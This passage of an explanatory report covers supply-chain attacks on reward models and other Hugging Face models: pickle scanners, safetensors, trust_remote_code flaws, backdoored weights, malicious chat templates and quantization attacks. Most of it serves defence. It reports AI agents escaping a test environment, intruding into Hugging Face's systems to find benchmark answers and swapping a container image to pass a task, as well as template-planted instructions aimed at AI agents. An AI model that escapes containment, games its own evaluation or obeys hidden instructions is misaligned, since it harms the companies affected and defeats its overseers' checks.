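Scanners can also miss unsafe files. Casey and colleagues found that Hugging Face's scanner had flagged only 38% of the files they classed as unsafe in 2024, mostly because it covered pickle but not other formats. Researchers have repeatedly built malicious files that evade scanners.

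#### A learned alternative

SafePickle, the detector that Ohayon and colleagues built, uses no list of functions. It counts how often each kind of instruction occurs in a pickle and divides by the total:

fᵢ = (number of instructions of kind i) / (number of all instructions)

The resulting proportions describe the file's structure regardless of its size. Ohayon and colleagues collected 648 honest and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face, labeled them by hand, and trained several standard classifiers on part of the collection. The best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. On the files held back for testing, it caught 87.5% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the honest ones.

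These percentages match a test set of 16 malicious and 130 benign files, so the detector caught 14 of the 16 malicious files. One more miss would have lowered the detection rate by six points. Picklescan caught 97.5% of the malicious files in the full collection but also flagged every benign file.

The paper's main comparison uses the F1 score, which combines missed files and false alarms in one number. SafePickle scores 90.01%, and the best existing scanner 62.75%. But the error rates show that SafePickle's figure is an average of its scores for detecting malicious and benign files, whereas the scanners' figures cover malicious files only. Calculated the scanners' way, SafePickle's score would be about 82%, which is still ahead but by less.

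Files that somebody else collected are a harder test for a detector. Ohayon and colleagues trained SafePickle on their own files and ran it on PickleBall's. It caught 93% of the malicious models but wrongly flagged 39% of the benign ones. Picklescan did better on both counts. When they retrained SafePickle on part of the PickleBall collection, its false alarms fell to about 4%. SafePickle had evidently learned what benign files look like in one collection, and this transferred poorly to another.

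SafePickle did well on small sets of difficult files. It identified all nine files that the team had rebuilt from earlier research on evading scanners. It also identified all five files in a set of real malware, while Picklescan and ModelScan each caught four. It takes under a millisecond per file. Ohayon and colleagues did not test the detector against attackers who tailor their files to it, which they leave to future work.

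The table compares results on the PickleBall collection. The two teams counted its contents slightly differently.

| Tool | How it decides | Malicious files stopped | Honest files rejected | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights-only mode | One allowlist | 100% | 38% | Kellas and colleagues |
| PickleBall | An allowlist for each library | 100% | 20% | Kellas and colleagues |
| ModelScan | Blocklist | 89% | 6% | Kellas and colleagues |
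| Tracer by Casey and colleagues | Watches the model load | 52% | 0% | Kellas and colleagues |
| Picklescan | Blocklist | 97% | 7% | Ohayon and colleagues |
| SafePickle, trained on other files | Learned from instruction counts | 93% | 39% | Ohayon and colleagues |

Small differences in this table mean little, because two studies got very different results from ModelScan on the PickleBall collection. Ohayon and colleagues found that it flagged every benign file, while Kellas and colleagues found that it flagged 6%. Ohayon and colleagues counted any issue that ModelScan reported as an alarm, which may explain part of the gap.

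A loader that uses an allowlist may reject a harmless file, in which case the user gets an error and has to find another way to open it. If a scanner misses a malicious file, the code runs when the user opens it. An allowlist is therefore the safer choice for a machine that trains models, and a scanner is useful mainly as an early warning.

### Safetensors

Safetensors avoids the problem by leaving out the instructions. Hugging Face released the format in September 2022. A file has three parts, which Hugging Face specifies exactly:

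- The first 8 bytes hold a whole number, N, which is the length of the header.
- The next N bytes are the header. It is written in JSON and gives each array's name, number type and shape, and where its data begins and ends.
- The rest of the file holds the numbers themselves.

If the header describes an array of 16-bit numbers with the shape 1 × 16 × 256, the data must take up 8,192 bytes, because there are 4,096 numbers of two bytes each. The loader can check this size against the start and end positions in the header before it reads the data.

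The header can't specify a function to call, and the loader treats everything after the header as numbers. If an attacker copied a program into that part of the file, the loader would read its bytes as weights and never run them. The header can't exceed 100 MB, a limit that PyTorch describes as protection against malformed files that would use up the machine's memory.

A program that reads even a simple format can have bugs, as the memory flaw in PyTorch's loader showed. Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI therefore paid for an outside audit of safetensors before making it their default. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues carried out the audit for the security firm Trail of Bits and reported it in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (2023). The firm's page *SafeTensors* (2023) lists two weeks of effort. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*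 presents the results as grounds for all three organizations to switch. Two weeks is a short review, though safetensors gives an auditor far less to examine than pickle does. The audit covered the library as it stood in 2023, not later changes.

Safetensors is now the usual choice for publishing large models. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (April 2026) calls it the default format on the company's hub and announces the project's transfer to the foundation that oversees PyTorch. Hugging Face is also working with PyTorch's developers so that PyTorch itself may use safetensors to save models.

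Pickle is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickles in 44.9% of the 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. About 21% offered only pickles, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. Repositories that contained pickles accounted for 2.1 billion downloads a month, but 1.7 billion of those were from repositories that also had a safetensors version, so the total doesn't show how often anyone opened a pickle.

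More recently, Ohayon and colleagues counted more than 1.3 million pickle files uploaded to Hugging Face over two quarters, compared with about 900,000 safetensors files. Some of these pickles come with models whose weights are in safetensors. Kellas and colleagues found versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that other people had fine-tuned and republished with an extra pickle file of training settings. Developers commonly make reward models by fine-tuning an existing language model, so a reward model can easily come with such a file too, although a program that only scores answers doesn't need to open it.

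Developers also have practical reasons to keep using pickle. A PyTorch file can store a model's structure and the state of an unfinished training run, but safetensors can't store either. A team can convert an old pickle to safetensors and share the result, but someone must first open the pickle with a restricted loader or on an isolated machine.

### Other formats that can run code

A model file can run code even if it doesn't use pickle. The neural network library Keras has a Lambda layer, which wraps any function the developer chooses. A model saved in the older Keras format, H5, can include a Lambda layer, and its function can run when someone loads the model. According to Casey and colleagues, Keras versions after 2.13 require the loading program to contain the function's definition, so an attacker would also have to persuade the victim to run a separate script.

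Researchers disagree on how to classify some other formats. Casey and colleagues call 59% of the model files in their 2024 survey unsafe, but they count files in ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries. Their attack on ONNX works only if the victim also runs a command hidden in the file's notes. Kellas and colleagues say that ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel format permit operations that someone could abuse in certain settings, but they report no real attacks. They know of no dangerous operations in GGUF, though the malicious GGUF models that Malspark found relied on their chat templates.

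### What safetensors leaves unprotected

A safetensors loader checks that the weights fit the header's description, but not that they are the weights the publisher trained. If someone alters a reward model's weights and saves them again, the new file passes the same check. PickleBall and weights-only mode don't address this either, and Kellas and colleagues explicitly exclude altered weights from the threats they consider.

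The safetensors format also doesn't restrict the other files in a repository. It doesn't store a model's structure, which for common models comes from a library the user already has, but for ArmoRM comes from Python code shipped with the weights.

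## Custom loading code and configuration files

Publishers ship Python files with a model when Transformers has no code for its design, as with ArmoRM's gating network. Hugging Face's *Customizing models* demonstrates this with ResNet, an image recognition model. The publisher writes one Python file for the model's settings and another for its layers and arithmetic. When the publisher registers the classes in these files and saves the model, Transformers lists the classes under `auto_map` in the configuration file. A user can then load the model by its repository name without knowing which files build it.

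The configuration file is plain JSON, so it can't call a function by itself as a pickle can. But its auto_map entry determines which Python code Transformers fetches. An entry can name a repository as well as a class, so the code may come from a different repository than the weights. A reviewer who reads every Python file stored with the weights may therefore miss the code that will run.

### What the user consents to

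The trust_remote_code setting, which lets Transformers run a publisher's code, is all or nothing. A user can't allow the code to define layers but forbid it to read files or open network connections.

The consent also covers whatever the repository contains at the time of download. Suppose a developer reads a reward model's Python file in January, finds it harmless and writes a training script that turns the setting on. If someone steals the publisher's password in March and changes the file, the next training run will download and execute the new version.

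Developers can prevent this by *pinning* the model to a fixed revision. Hugging Face stores model repositories in Git, which records each saved state of the files as a *commit* and computes the commit's ID from its contents. Users can specify a commit ID, a tag or a branch when they load a model. A branch moves forward with each change, and a publisher can move a tag to a different commit, but a full commit ID always refers to the same files. The Transformers documentation has strongly encouraged users who turn on `trust_remote_code` to pin a commit unless they fully trust the author.

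Pinning makes it worthwhile to read the code. A developer can read ArmoRM's Python file once, pin that commit and know that every training machine will build the model with the same code. If an intruder later takes over the publisher's account, the developer's runs won't load the intruder's changes.

Pinning a commit doesn't help if that commit is already malicious, because the developer will run the same malicious code every time. Pinning also delays legitimate fixes, and it doesn't cover everything the code uses. If auto_map refers to a second repository, the developer has to pin that repository's version separately. The Python file may also import other packages, as the ResNet example does with timm, a library of image models, and it will use whatever versions are installed on the machine.

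### Flaws that bypassed the setting in 2026

When trust_remote_code is off, no code from a model's repository should run. In 2026 researchers disclosed at least five flaws in Hugging Face's libraries that let it run anyway. The table lists them by CVE number, the standard public label for a software flaw.

| Flaw | Library | Affected versions | Fixed version | Severity out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
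| CVE-2026-4372 | Transformers | All before 5.3.0, or 4.56.0 to 5.2.x according to its finders | 5.3.0 | 7.8 |
| CVE-2026-5241 | Transformers | 5.2.0 | None listed, but 5.2.0 is the last affected | 7.7 or 9.6 |
| CVE-2026-44513 | Diffusers | All before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-44827 | Diffusers | Before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-45804 | Diffusers | All before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 | 7.5 |

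#### Transformers

The first flaw let a value in a model's configuration file make Transformers fetch and run code from another repository without warning the user. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), published on May 24, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) both list every version before 5.3.0 as affected.

Pluto Security, the firm that found the flaw, gives a narrower range in *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*, which traces the vulnerable code to version 4.56.0, released on August 29, 2025. The code was dangerous only on machines that also had the optional kernels package, which lets Transformers download faster versions of some calculations.

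The number of people at risk depended on how many had installed the optional kernels package. Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions in the 27 weeks before the fix, but only about 1.7 million downloads of kernels. Downloads are a poor measure of users, since automated systems install the same package repeatedly, but the gap suggests that the flaw threatened only a small share of installations. Pluto Security argues that these were the most valuable ones, because kernels is common on machines with graphics processors, which often hold cloud credentials and training data. Machines that train a policy against a reward model fit that description.

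Pluto Security reported the flaw on February 23, 2026, and Hugging Face released the fix on March 4. In the release notes, Hugging Face listed "a security vulnerability" among several routine repairs without giving its severity. The public advisory came 81 days after the fix, so most users had little reason to update quickly before late May. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

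Version 5.3.0 ignores the dangerous values when it reads a configuration file. It also requires trust_remote_code for downloaded calculation code unless the code comes from an official Hugging Face collection. Pluto Security points out that the first change is a blocklist, so it would miss any dangerous value the maintainers hadn't thought of. Pluto Security would prefer an allowlist of values that a configuration file may set.

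The second Transformers flaw affected LightGlue, a model that matches points between images. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), published on June 3, explains that a publisher could use a LightGlue configuration file to turn on trust_remote_code for part of the loading process, even if the user had explicitly turned it off. GitLab links to the fix.

OSV rates this flaw 7.7, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2290* (2026), a copy of the entry in the Python advisory database, rates it 9.6. The lower score applies if the attack is difficult and the attacker needs some existing access. The higher score applies if neither is true and the attack could also disable the victim's system. A team that upgrades only for "critical" flaws might therefore act on the 9.6 entry and ignore the 7.7 one.

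#### Diffusers

A developer who trains an image generator against a reward model may load the generator with Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes research by Zafran Security that traced three flaws in the library to the same mistake. Diffusers checked for custom code at one step and loaded it at another, so code that the check missed could still be loaded and run.

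This happened in several ways:

- Diffusers never reached the check when a user loaded a copy of a model from their own disk, as OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) explains. If the custom code came from a second repository, Diffusers checked the first one instead.
- A repository could change between the check and the load, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026). Pinning a commit should prevent this, because the files in a commit can't change.
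- In the flaw that OSV's *PYSEC-2026-41* (2026) covers, the check and the loader disagreed about which file to look for.

Saving a local copy of a model is a sensible precaution for keeping its version fixed, but a team that did so lost the check on custom code.

Zafran reported two of the flaws on March 19, and Hugging Face released version 0.38.0 on May 1. The new version runs the check when the library loads any custom code, whether downloaded or local. When Zafran published its research on July 27, it also disclosed a similar flaw in Transformers, which Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged.

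### A credential stealer that relied on consent

The fake Llama model that an AI agent uploaded on November 24, 2026, used its auto_map entry to load Python files that stole credentials, without exploiting any of these flaws. The agent had also put malicious code in two pickle files and in the chat template. ThreatRoundup notes that PyTorch's default weights-only mode blocks the pickles and that Transformers' restrictions on chat templates block the template code. On an up-to-date machine using Transformers, only the Python files could run, and only if the user had turned on trust_remote_code.

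The code collected passwords and keys from the settings of running programs, along with any tokens that identified those programs to other machines in their group. It then uploaded them to the attacker's own repository on Hugging Face. A company that allows its model servers to contact Hugging Face might therefore see nothing unusual in its network traffic. ThreatRoundup recommends letting these servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

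The agent's own machine was the first to run the code, so the agent published its own API key and database password. Five hours later, the same account posted a second fake model, which had no weights and contained code that seemed written for one particular model-serving system. Hugging Face showed no warning on this model before disabling it. Nobody has publicly identified the person directing the agent.

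### Who is responsible for code that runs

Hugging Face's maintainers treat running a publisher's code as the user's choice, which explains the default and the advice to read the code first. The advisory for CVE-2026-44513 puts a similar burden on people who can't upgrade immediately. It advises them to load only from fully trusted, audited sources and to search local copies for unexpected Python files, but says that only upgrading fixes the problem completely.

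There is a good case for letting users decide whether to run a model's custom code. A library can't determine whether an unfamiliar Python file is malicious, and if it blocked all such files, nobody could publish a new design like ArmoRM until the maintainers had added it to Transformers. Users also know what is on their machines, and can decide that a risk is acceptable on an empty test server but not on a training cluster.

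Security researchers object that the setting makes people feel safer than they are. Pluto Security says organizations write policies to keep it off and conclude that loading a model is then harmless. It compares the first Transformers flaw with the 2025 flaw in PyTorch's weights-only mode, and advises treating loading any model as running code, whatever the settings. Zafran similarly complains that people treat the contents of AI repositories in general as passive data.

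The documentation also makes it routine to consent to running remote code. *Customizing models* says that users need to turn on `trust_remote_code` to load a custom model. The page links to a guide to loading custom models but gives no security warning itself. A developer who copies one of RLHFlow's unpinned examples for ArmoRM has agreed to run future versions of the code, probably without thinking about it.

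The maintainers' argument works for ArmoRM, whose Python file is short enough to read in a few minutes. It is much weaker for a year-old training job that downloads the latest version on every run, because nobody is making a choice any more. It doesn't apply to the 2026 flaws, because the code ran even though users had left the setting off.

### What loaded code can reach

Hugging Face's July 2026 intrusion is the most detailed public case of what can happen after untrusted content runs code on a company's machines. It started with a dataset instead of a model, but the cause was similar. An automated program read files a stranger had uploaded and ran the stranger's code. Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that the attacker had used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in its dataset processing, one in a dataset loader and one in the handling of a configuration file.

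At the time, Hugging Face didn't know which model was behind the attack. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) stated that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never intended to release. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks to measure their abilities on the ExploitGym benchmark. The models escaped from the test environment to the internet and searched Hugging Face for the answers.

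Hugging Face first described both weaknesses as ways to run code. The security company Elastic notes that a later account, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), corrected this. One weakness only exposed files, and the other ran code. The technical report that OpenAI published afterwards describes how the access grew:

1. On July 11, a Hugging Face *worker*, a program that processes datasets automatically, opened a dataset that the agents had uploaded. It returned files from its own machine, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems.
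2. Later that day, the agents used the second weakness to run commands on a worker. They eventually ran code on 41 workers.
3. From one of these workers, they gained full control of the machine underneath it.
4. They found credentials for other *clusters*, groups of machines managed together. They gained administrator-level access to one cluster and started a program with access to the underlying machine in another.
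5. By July 13, they had also collected credentials for cloud accounts, the company's private network, its source code and its messaging system, and had downloaded four private code repositories.

It took the agents less than 13 hours to get from code on a single worker to control over parts of several clusters.

A worker that loads a reward model is in a similar position. Besides a hub token, it may have network connections to other workers and credentials for shared storage. Even the first weakness, which ran no code, was enough to leak production credentials.

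The permissions on those credentials partly determine what the code can access. An agent running GPT-5.6 used the second weakness on a different worker and obtained temporary credentials that let it read information about that worker and its machine, but the cluster refused its broader requests. Pluto Security recommends loading models in an isolated container with no production credentials or outgoing network access.

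Most attackers would probably not get as far as these agents. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events, and the research model was trained to be unusually persistent. The program in the November case only collected the secrets it could reach and sent them off. But a stolen hub token can be enough to alter a publisher's models, so even a simple credential stealer could lead to tampering.

Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models and verified that its container images and published packages were clean. However, on July 13 the intruders changed one of the company's private source repositories and opened a draft request to merge their changes, which made the company's automated build system run their code. According to OpenAI, the request was closed without anything being merged or released. The agents were looking for answers to a test, and an intruder who wanted to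 alter models might have used the same access differently.

One of the agents replaced a trusted container image inside OpenAI. The company keeps local copies of software packages and container images for its research systems, and the agent got this store to save its own image under the name of one from CyberGym, another security benchmark. The agent was trying to get the machine it had been told to attack to start from the replacement, which would have let it complete the task. OpenAI found no sign that any machine had run the image. If one had, the model would have tampered with the environment meant to measure it.

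## Tampering that runs no code: altered weights, templates and converted copies

A developer can load a reward model from safetensors files, leave trust_remote_code off, pin the commit and still get manipulated scores. The scores depend on the weights and on the text the model reads, and an attacker can change either without adding code. Many people also run converted copies, whose weights differ from the original's by design.

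### Altered weights

A person reading the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model can't tell whether any of them is wrong. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to install hidden behavior. An attacker can fine-tune the model, continuing its training on examples chosen for the purpose, or edit the weights directly without any training. Many defenses look for traces of fine-tuning, especially in adapters, so they miss direct edits.

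Direct weight editing began as a way to update a model's facts. ROME (2022) changed selected weights so that a language model would give a new answer to a factual question, and BadEdit (2024) used similar edits to plant a backdoor. *Sleeper Agents*, also from 2024, is the best-known demonstration of planting a backdoor through fine-tuning.

Li, Han and colleagues planted three known backdoors in 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. With the trigger present, the models answered between 18% and 70% of harmful test questions, depending on the model, the backdoor and the position of the trigger. Words other than the intended trigger also set off the behavior, so a tester may not need to guess the exact one. The team's defense, which disables about 0.1% of a model's neurons, cut the success of such attacks by more than 95% on six open models. Those models kept 97% of their normal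 performance on average.

Ordinary benchmarks miss these changes because they report an average. A reward model benchmark typically presents pairs of answers and counts how often the model gives the better one a higher score. If tampering affects only 10 pairs out of 2,000, accuracy falls by at most half a percentage point. A backdoor doesn't lower accuracy at all unless one of the test questions contains the trigger.

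In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) directly edited published image-safety classifiers so that they passed unsafe images containing a hidden mark. The altered classifiers passed 93% to 100% of the marked images they would otherwise have flagged, while their scores on three ordinary benchmarks changed by at most 0.02 on a 0-to-1 scale. On one benchmark, an altered copy of Google's ShieldGemma 2 scored 0.68, compared with 0.67 for the original.

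In the same study, an AI auditor that could read the weights but not run the model flagged every altered model and none of the clean ones. However, the experiments produced only seven altered models, all with small, localized edits. Fine-tuning usually spreads its changes across many more weights, so the auditor might do worse on a fine-tuned backdoor.

People on Hugging Face often modify models openly, so a difference from the original weights doesn't prove an attack. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which indicate that someone removed the safety restrictions. Those publishers advertise the change, but a developer who downloads a reward model needs to know about changes the publisher didn't mention.

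### Altered templates and tokenizers

A chat template adds markers that separate the user's words from the model's, in the format used in the model's training. It can contain conditions and loops, so it can also add or omit text depending on the conversation's content.

Most software runs templates in a restricted mode that blocks access to the rest of the machine. In 2024, a flaw in one Python library let templates run arbitrary code, and its maintainers fixed it by adding such restrictions. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that restricted mode doesn't protect the model's answers. An altered template only has to add an instruction, which ordinary template features allow. The instruction never appears in the chat window, and the model treats it as coming from whoever set up the system.

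Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families on factual questions. They used templates that added a hidden instruction to answer incorrectly whenever a chosen phrase appeared. To separate the effect of the template from the effect of the phrase, they ran each model under four conditions with 500 questions in each:

| Template | Chosen phrase in the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 89.6% correct on average |
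| Original | Yes | Almost unchanged |
| Altered | No | Almost unchanged |
| Altered | Yes | 14.8% correct on average |

The wrong answers were plausible. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had originally planned for him, one model correctly answered the priesthood with the original template but medicine with the altered one. Models that followed instructions better tended to be easier to mislead, although Fogel and colleagues don't claim that one caused the other. Results were similar across four programs for running models.

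Fogel and colleagues also uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face and later removed them. Hugging Face's security scan of a representative model finished without a warning. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, a program for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper came out.

Templates are much easier to check than weights because they are readable text. A user can compare a downloaded template line by line with the one in the maker's repository. Fogel and colleagues object that a scanner that flagged every difference would raise too many false alarms, because many organizations customize templates for good reasons. But the researchers also counted only 3,130 distinct chat templates among the more than 1.8 million GGUF files that Hugging Face hosted in April 2026. A small team at the hub could probably read them all and then review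 new ones as they appeared.

Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) tested 15 language and vision models in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* and found that changing *wrappers*, the scripts that prepare a model's input and process its output, could alter the final answers without changing the model. They argue that people routinely verify weights but leave wrappers, templates and configuration files weakly protected.

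Altering the tokenizer can also change the model's input. The tokenizer gives each piece of text a number, which selects the row of the weights that represents that piece. If someone changes which number stands for a word, the model processes it as a different word even though the weights are intact. Users would quickly notice a crude change that garbled everything, but a change to a few rare words could go unnoticed for a long time, and a safety classifier may depend on those words. The experiments by Fogel and colleagues altered only templates, so they don't measure this risk.

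### Malspark's scan of Hugging Face

Until late 2026, altered templates had been demonstrated only in the laboratory. Malspark then found five malicious GGUF models that used them in real attacks. The models came from two accounts and had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports that Malspark's scan covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on November 26. According to ThreatRoundup, the scan examined 572,184 chat templates without running them.

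Despite the headline, the number of victims is unknown because Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, as Düzgün acknowledges in the text. Loading any of these models did not by itself infect a machine. An account called Mir2k published two of them, which had a Windows trojan hidden in the model file. Their templates made the model start every reply with a command, and the trojan ran only if the user copied and ran that command. An account called timdedid published the other three. Their templates inserted a fake instruction for AI agents to download and run a script. This attack worked only if the agent followed the instruction and had permission to run commands.

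The Mir2k templates were harmless at first. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) gives the sequence:

1. Mir2k uploaded the two models on November 22 and 24 with clean templates. The trojan was already in the files, but nothing would start it.
2. On November 26, Mir2k replaced both templates with malicious ones.
3. By November 29, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, including timdedid's. A copy of one timdedid model was still available from Ollama, another source of models for local use, where it had 173 downloads.

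Anyone who had read the templates on November 25 would have found nothing wrong. Hugging Face checks every file at each commit, according to its *Malware Scanning*, but ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files. Pinning the earlier commit would have kept the clean template, but the user would still have had a trojan on disk.

The scan found five repositories out of 3.27 million. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scan included 226,310 GGUF repositories, so five is about one in 45,000 of those. The count includes only what the scan could detect. Malspark's published tool checks templates and hidden data in GGUF files but doesn't test how a model behaves, so a model with altered weights and a normal template would pass. The scan also covered a single day, so the count excludes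 templates altered after that.

### How a template can change a reward

Fogel and colleagues tested models that write text, and nobody in the Malspark cases targeted a reward model. The same mechanism applies to reward models in principle, because a reward model never sees the prompt and the response directly. It sees what the template makes of them:

score(x, y) = f(T(x, y))

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is the response, T is the template and f is the calculation that the weights perform. Replacing T can change the score even if f, x and y stay the same.

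If a faulty template leaves out the user's question, the reward model has to score the answer alone, so it will probably favor answers that look good in general, such as long and confident ones. A missing marker between the question and the answer could also shift the scores, because the model wasn't trained on that format. Either fault could be an accident. In a model like ArmoRM, changes to the prompt could also change how much each of the 19 ratings counts, because the gating network sets those weights based on the prompt.

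A template change that raised the score of every response to a prompt by 0.5 would do little damage, because the ranking of the responses would stay the same and many training methods use only the differences between their scores. A change is harmful when it affects some responses more than others. Such a change would also be hard to spot in a training log, which usually records the prompt, the response and the score but not the formatted text that the reward model received.

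### Converted copies

Volunteers who make quantized copies usually start from full-precision weights, typically 16 bits per number. Fogel and colleagues estimate that GGUF accounts for about 89.5% of the quantized models on Hugging Face. A volunteer could alter the weights or the template during conversion, but a converted copy can also misbehave when the volunteer was honest.

Quantization replaces each weight with a nearby value from a short list. In a common form of 4-bit quantization, the software picks a scale s and an offset m for each small group of weights, stores a whole number q from 0 to 15 for each weight w, and later reconstructs an approximate weight w′:

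q = round((w − m) / s)

w′ = q·s + m

With a scale of 0.1 and an offset of −0.8, a weight of 0.234 gives q = 10, and the model the user runs has a weight of 0.2 instead. Billions of such small errors normally make little difference to the answers, but the converted copy is still a slightly different model, so its behavior can differ from the original's in ways that a test of the original won't reveal.

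Researchers first exploited these differences in image classifiers. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) traces the idea from image classifiers to language models, where quantization can trigger harmful behavior without any special input. The early attacks worked only on simple rounding. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) showed that the more elaborate methods used in GGUF files are vulnerable too. In their scenario, the publisher tampers with the full-precision weights, and an honest volunteer then converts them with ordinary software. Repeating the conversion to check the volunteer's work would therefore reproduce the problem.

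They tested three models, nine GGUF types and three kinds of bad behavior. The table shows their results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in a popular 4-bit type. Each row describes a separately altered model.

| Measure | Original model, full precision | Altered model, full precision | Altered model, 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completions with no detected security flaw | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
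| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Answers that mention a chosen brand | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

At full precision, the first altered model wrote safer code than the original, so a security test would have made it look like the better choice. General tests of the 4-bit copies wouldn't have revealed much, because they scored at most 1.3 points below the original model on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and users expect a loss of that size from quantization. Egashira and colleagues also altered four small models that had gone through safety training. Attempts to get around that training succeeded at most 15% of the time at full precision, but between 75% and 94% of the time on the 4-bit copies.

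On two quantization methods outside GGUF, the attack still produced insecure code, but the chosen brand appeared in only about 1% of answers. Adding a little random noise to the weights before conversion restored the original level of code security. The right amount of noise differed between models, and too much made the model worse, so the amount would need to be calibrated for each model.

*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments Only Requires a Disguised Adapter* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) later extended the finding to a safety classifier. The researchers built a content-moderation adapter that wrongly passed 7.33% of requests in a targeted category at full precision, the same rate as the genuine adapter, but between 47.67% and 94% once the base model was quantized. They recommend testing an adapter at the precision it will run at, and again whenever that precision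 changes. This advice is also useful for reward models, since a team may evaluate one at full precision and then quantize it to save memory during training.

Several groups are working on repairs. *ReQOR* (2026) assumes that the defender doesn't know whether a model is compromised or what it might do. Its method therefore uses only harmless inputs and is designed to reverse the changes that quantization causes inside the model.

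Quantizing a suspicious model is not a reliable way to clean it. When Dabholkar and colleagues quantized their altered classifiers, the hidden behavior survived intact in one copy of ShieldGemma 2. In most of the others it disappeared, but those classifiers also stopped giving sensible answers to normal images. The genuine classifiers worked normally after the same conversion, so a downloaded copy that breaks when quantized is worth inspecting if the maker's version doesn't break.

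### How common silent tampering is

There appears to be no public case of someone secretly altering a reward model and distributing it. The five models Malspark found were all "uncensored" language models, and neither account presented them as oversight components. Their makers also wanted to run programs on other people's machines, and doing so leaves traces that investigators know how to find.

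This is weak evidence that silent tampering is rare. Hugging Face's scan missed the change in Fogel and colleagues' test upload even though it was in readable text, and altered weights are even harder to recognize. To find them, someone would have to compare the model with a trusted original, audit its weights or happen to test the changed behavior.

There are also reasons to expect few cases so far. Altering a reward model pays less than theft, and it is slow and uncertain. The attacker has to wait for a developer to train a policy with the model and deploy that policy, and may never learn whether either happened. The attack makes more sense for someone who already knows which reward model a particular developer uses, and such an attacker doesn't need to publish anything that would attract thousands of downloads.

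## What a tampered reward model does to the policy trained on it

The damage from false scores depends on how hard training pushes the policy toward high scores and on what the policy was likely to write before training.

### The training objective

A policy trained to maximize reward alone tends to drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, called the *reference model*, and charge the policy for moving away from it. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI paper on this kind of training, subtracted the charge from each score:

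R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

In this formula, r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes y, and π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes the policy for drifting from the reference model. If the policy is ten times as likely as the reference model to write some response, the penalty for that response is β ln 10, or about 2.3β. The average of the log term over the policy's responses is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Training thus aims to maximize expected reward minus β times the KL divergence.

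This problem has an exact solution. Under the best possible policy, R is the same for every response, because otherwise the policy could gain by moving a little probability from a response with a low R to one with a high R. Setting R equal to a constant and solving for π gives:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The new probability of a response is proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) briefly derives this formula and describes the result as tilting the original model by the reward. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to statistical physics and to control theory papers from 2005 and 2007.

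For any two responses a and b, the formula simplifies to a statement about odds:

new odds of a over b = reference odds × exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

Only the difference between the scores matters, and nothing in the formula depends on whether the scores are right.

### A worked example

Suppose β is 0.5 and the policy can give either an acceptable response or a bad one. An untampered reward model scores the acceptable response +1 and the bad one −1. The gap of 2 divided by β is 4, so training divides the odds of a bad response by e⁴, or about 55. If someone swaps the two scores, training multiplies those odds by the same factor.

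| Probability of a bad response in the reference model | After training on honest scores | After training on swapped scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 86% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 36% |
| 0.01% | 0.0002% | 0.5% |

In the middle row, swapping the scores gives the bad response a weight of 0.01 × e², or 0.074, and the acceptable one a weight of 0.99 × e⁻², or 0.134. The bad response's share is then 0.074 / 0.208, or about 36%. The same swap raises a bad response that starts at 0.01% to only about 0.5%. A false reward therefore does the most harm when it favors bad behavior that the policy already samples.

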